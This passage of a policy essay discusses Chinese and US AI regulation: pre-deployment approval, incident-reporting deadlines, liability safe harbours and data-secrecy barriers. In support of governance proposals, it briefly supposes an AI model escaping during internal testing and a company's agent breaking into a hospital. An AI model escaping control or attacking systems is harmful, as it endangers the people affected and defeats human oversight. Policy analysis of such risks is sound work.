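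Zhang and colleagues would make this compulsory through the approval process for public chatbots. A company already has to keep records on its training data and test its model for the 31 risks in the national standard. Under the proposal, it would also have to keep a safety policy and pass tests for catastrophic risks. Chinese officials could adopt this without accepting any Western theory about superintelligence, as long as they treated AI as another possible cause of disaster.

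The proposal has a serious gap, because it requires approval only just before a company offers its model to the public. A model can escape during internal testing, when there is no public service to approve, and the Interim Measures don't cover research and development at all. To close the gap, legislators would have to require approval before training or internal use. The model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would partly close it by requiring permits before companies develop some systems.

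Compulsion seems necessary. Three Chinese companies promised to publish safety frameworks under commitments dating from the 2024 Seoul summit, and none had done so by December 2025. Eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish, so at least five were from other countries. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

Lawyers have the most to offer on incident reporting. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. China and the United States would have to choose a deadline for their channel and decide how serious an incident must be before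 it is reported. Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as something that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. That definition is sensible for deciding which risks need a safety policy, but its threshold is much too high for incident reports, because the warning would come too late.

Liability discourages companies from reporting accidents, because a company that tells the government its agent has escaped also gives every victim evidence for a lawsuit. The more strictly the law punishes accidents, the more reason a company has to wait and hope that nobody notices. Under the European code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which helps a little. Chinese scholars could go further by adapting the safe harbour that Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan designed for copyright. The adapted rule could reduce the penalty for a company that reports on time and helps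 to stop the system, while still giving victims full compensation.

Secrecy is another problem for lawyers. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital, the FBI would want the company's logs immediately. But under China's Data Security Law, the company would first need official approval, and getting it could easily take longer than the 24 hours in the sample definition. Lawyers on both sides could prepare a standing approval that covers a short list of technical details, such as the addresses of the affected servers and the commands that stop the agent, and excludes users' conversations and the model itself.
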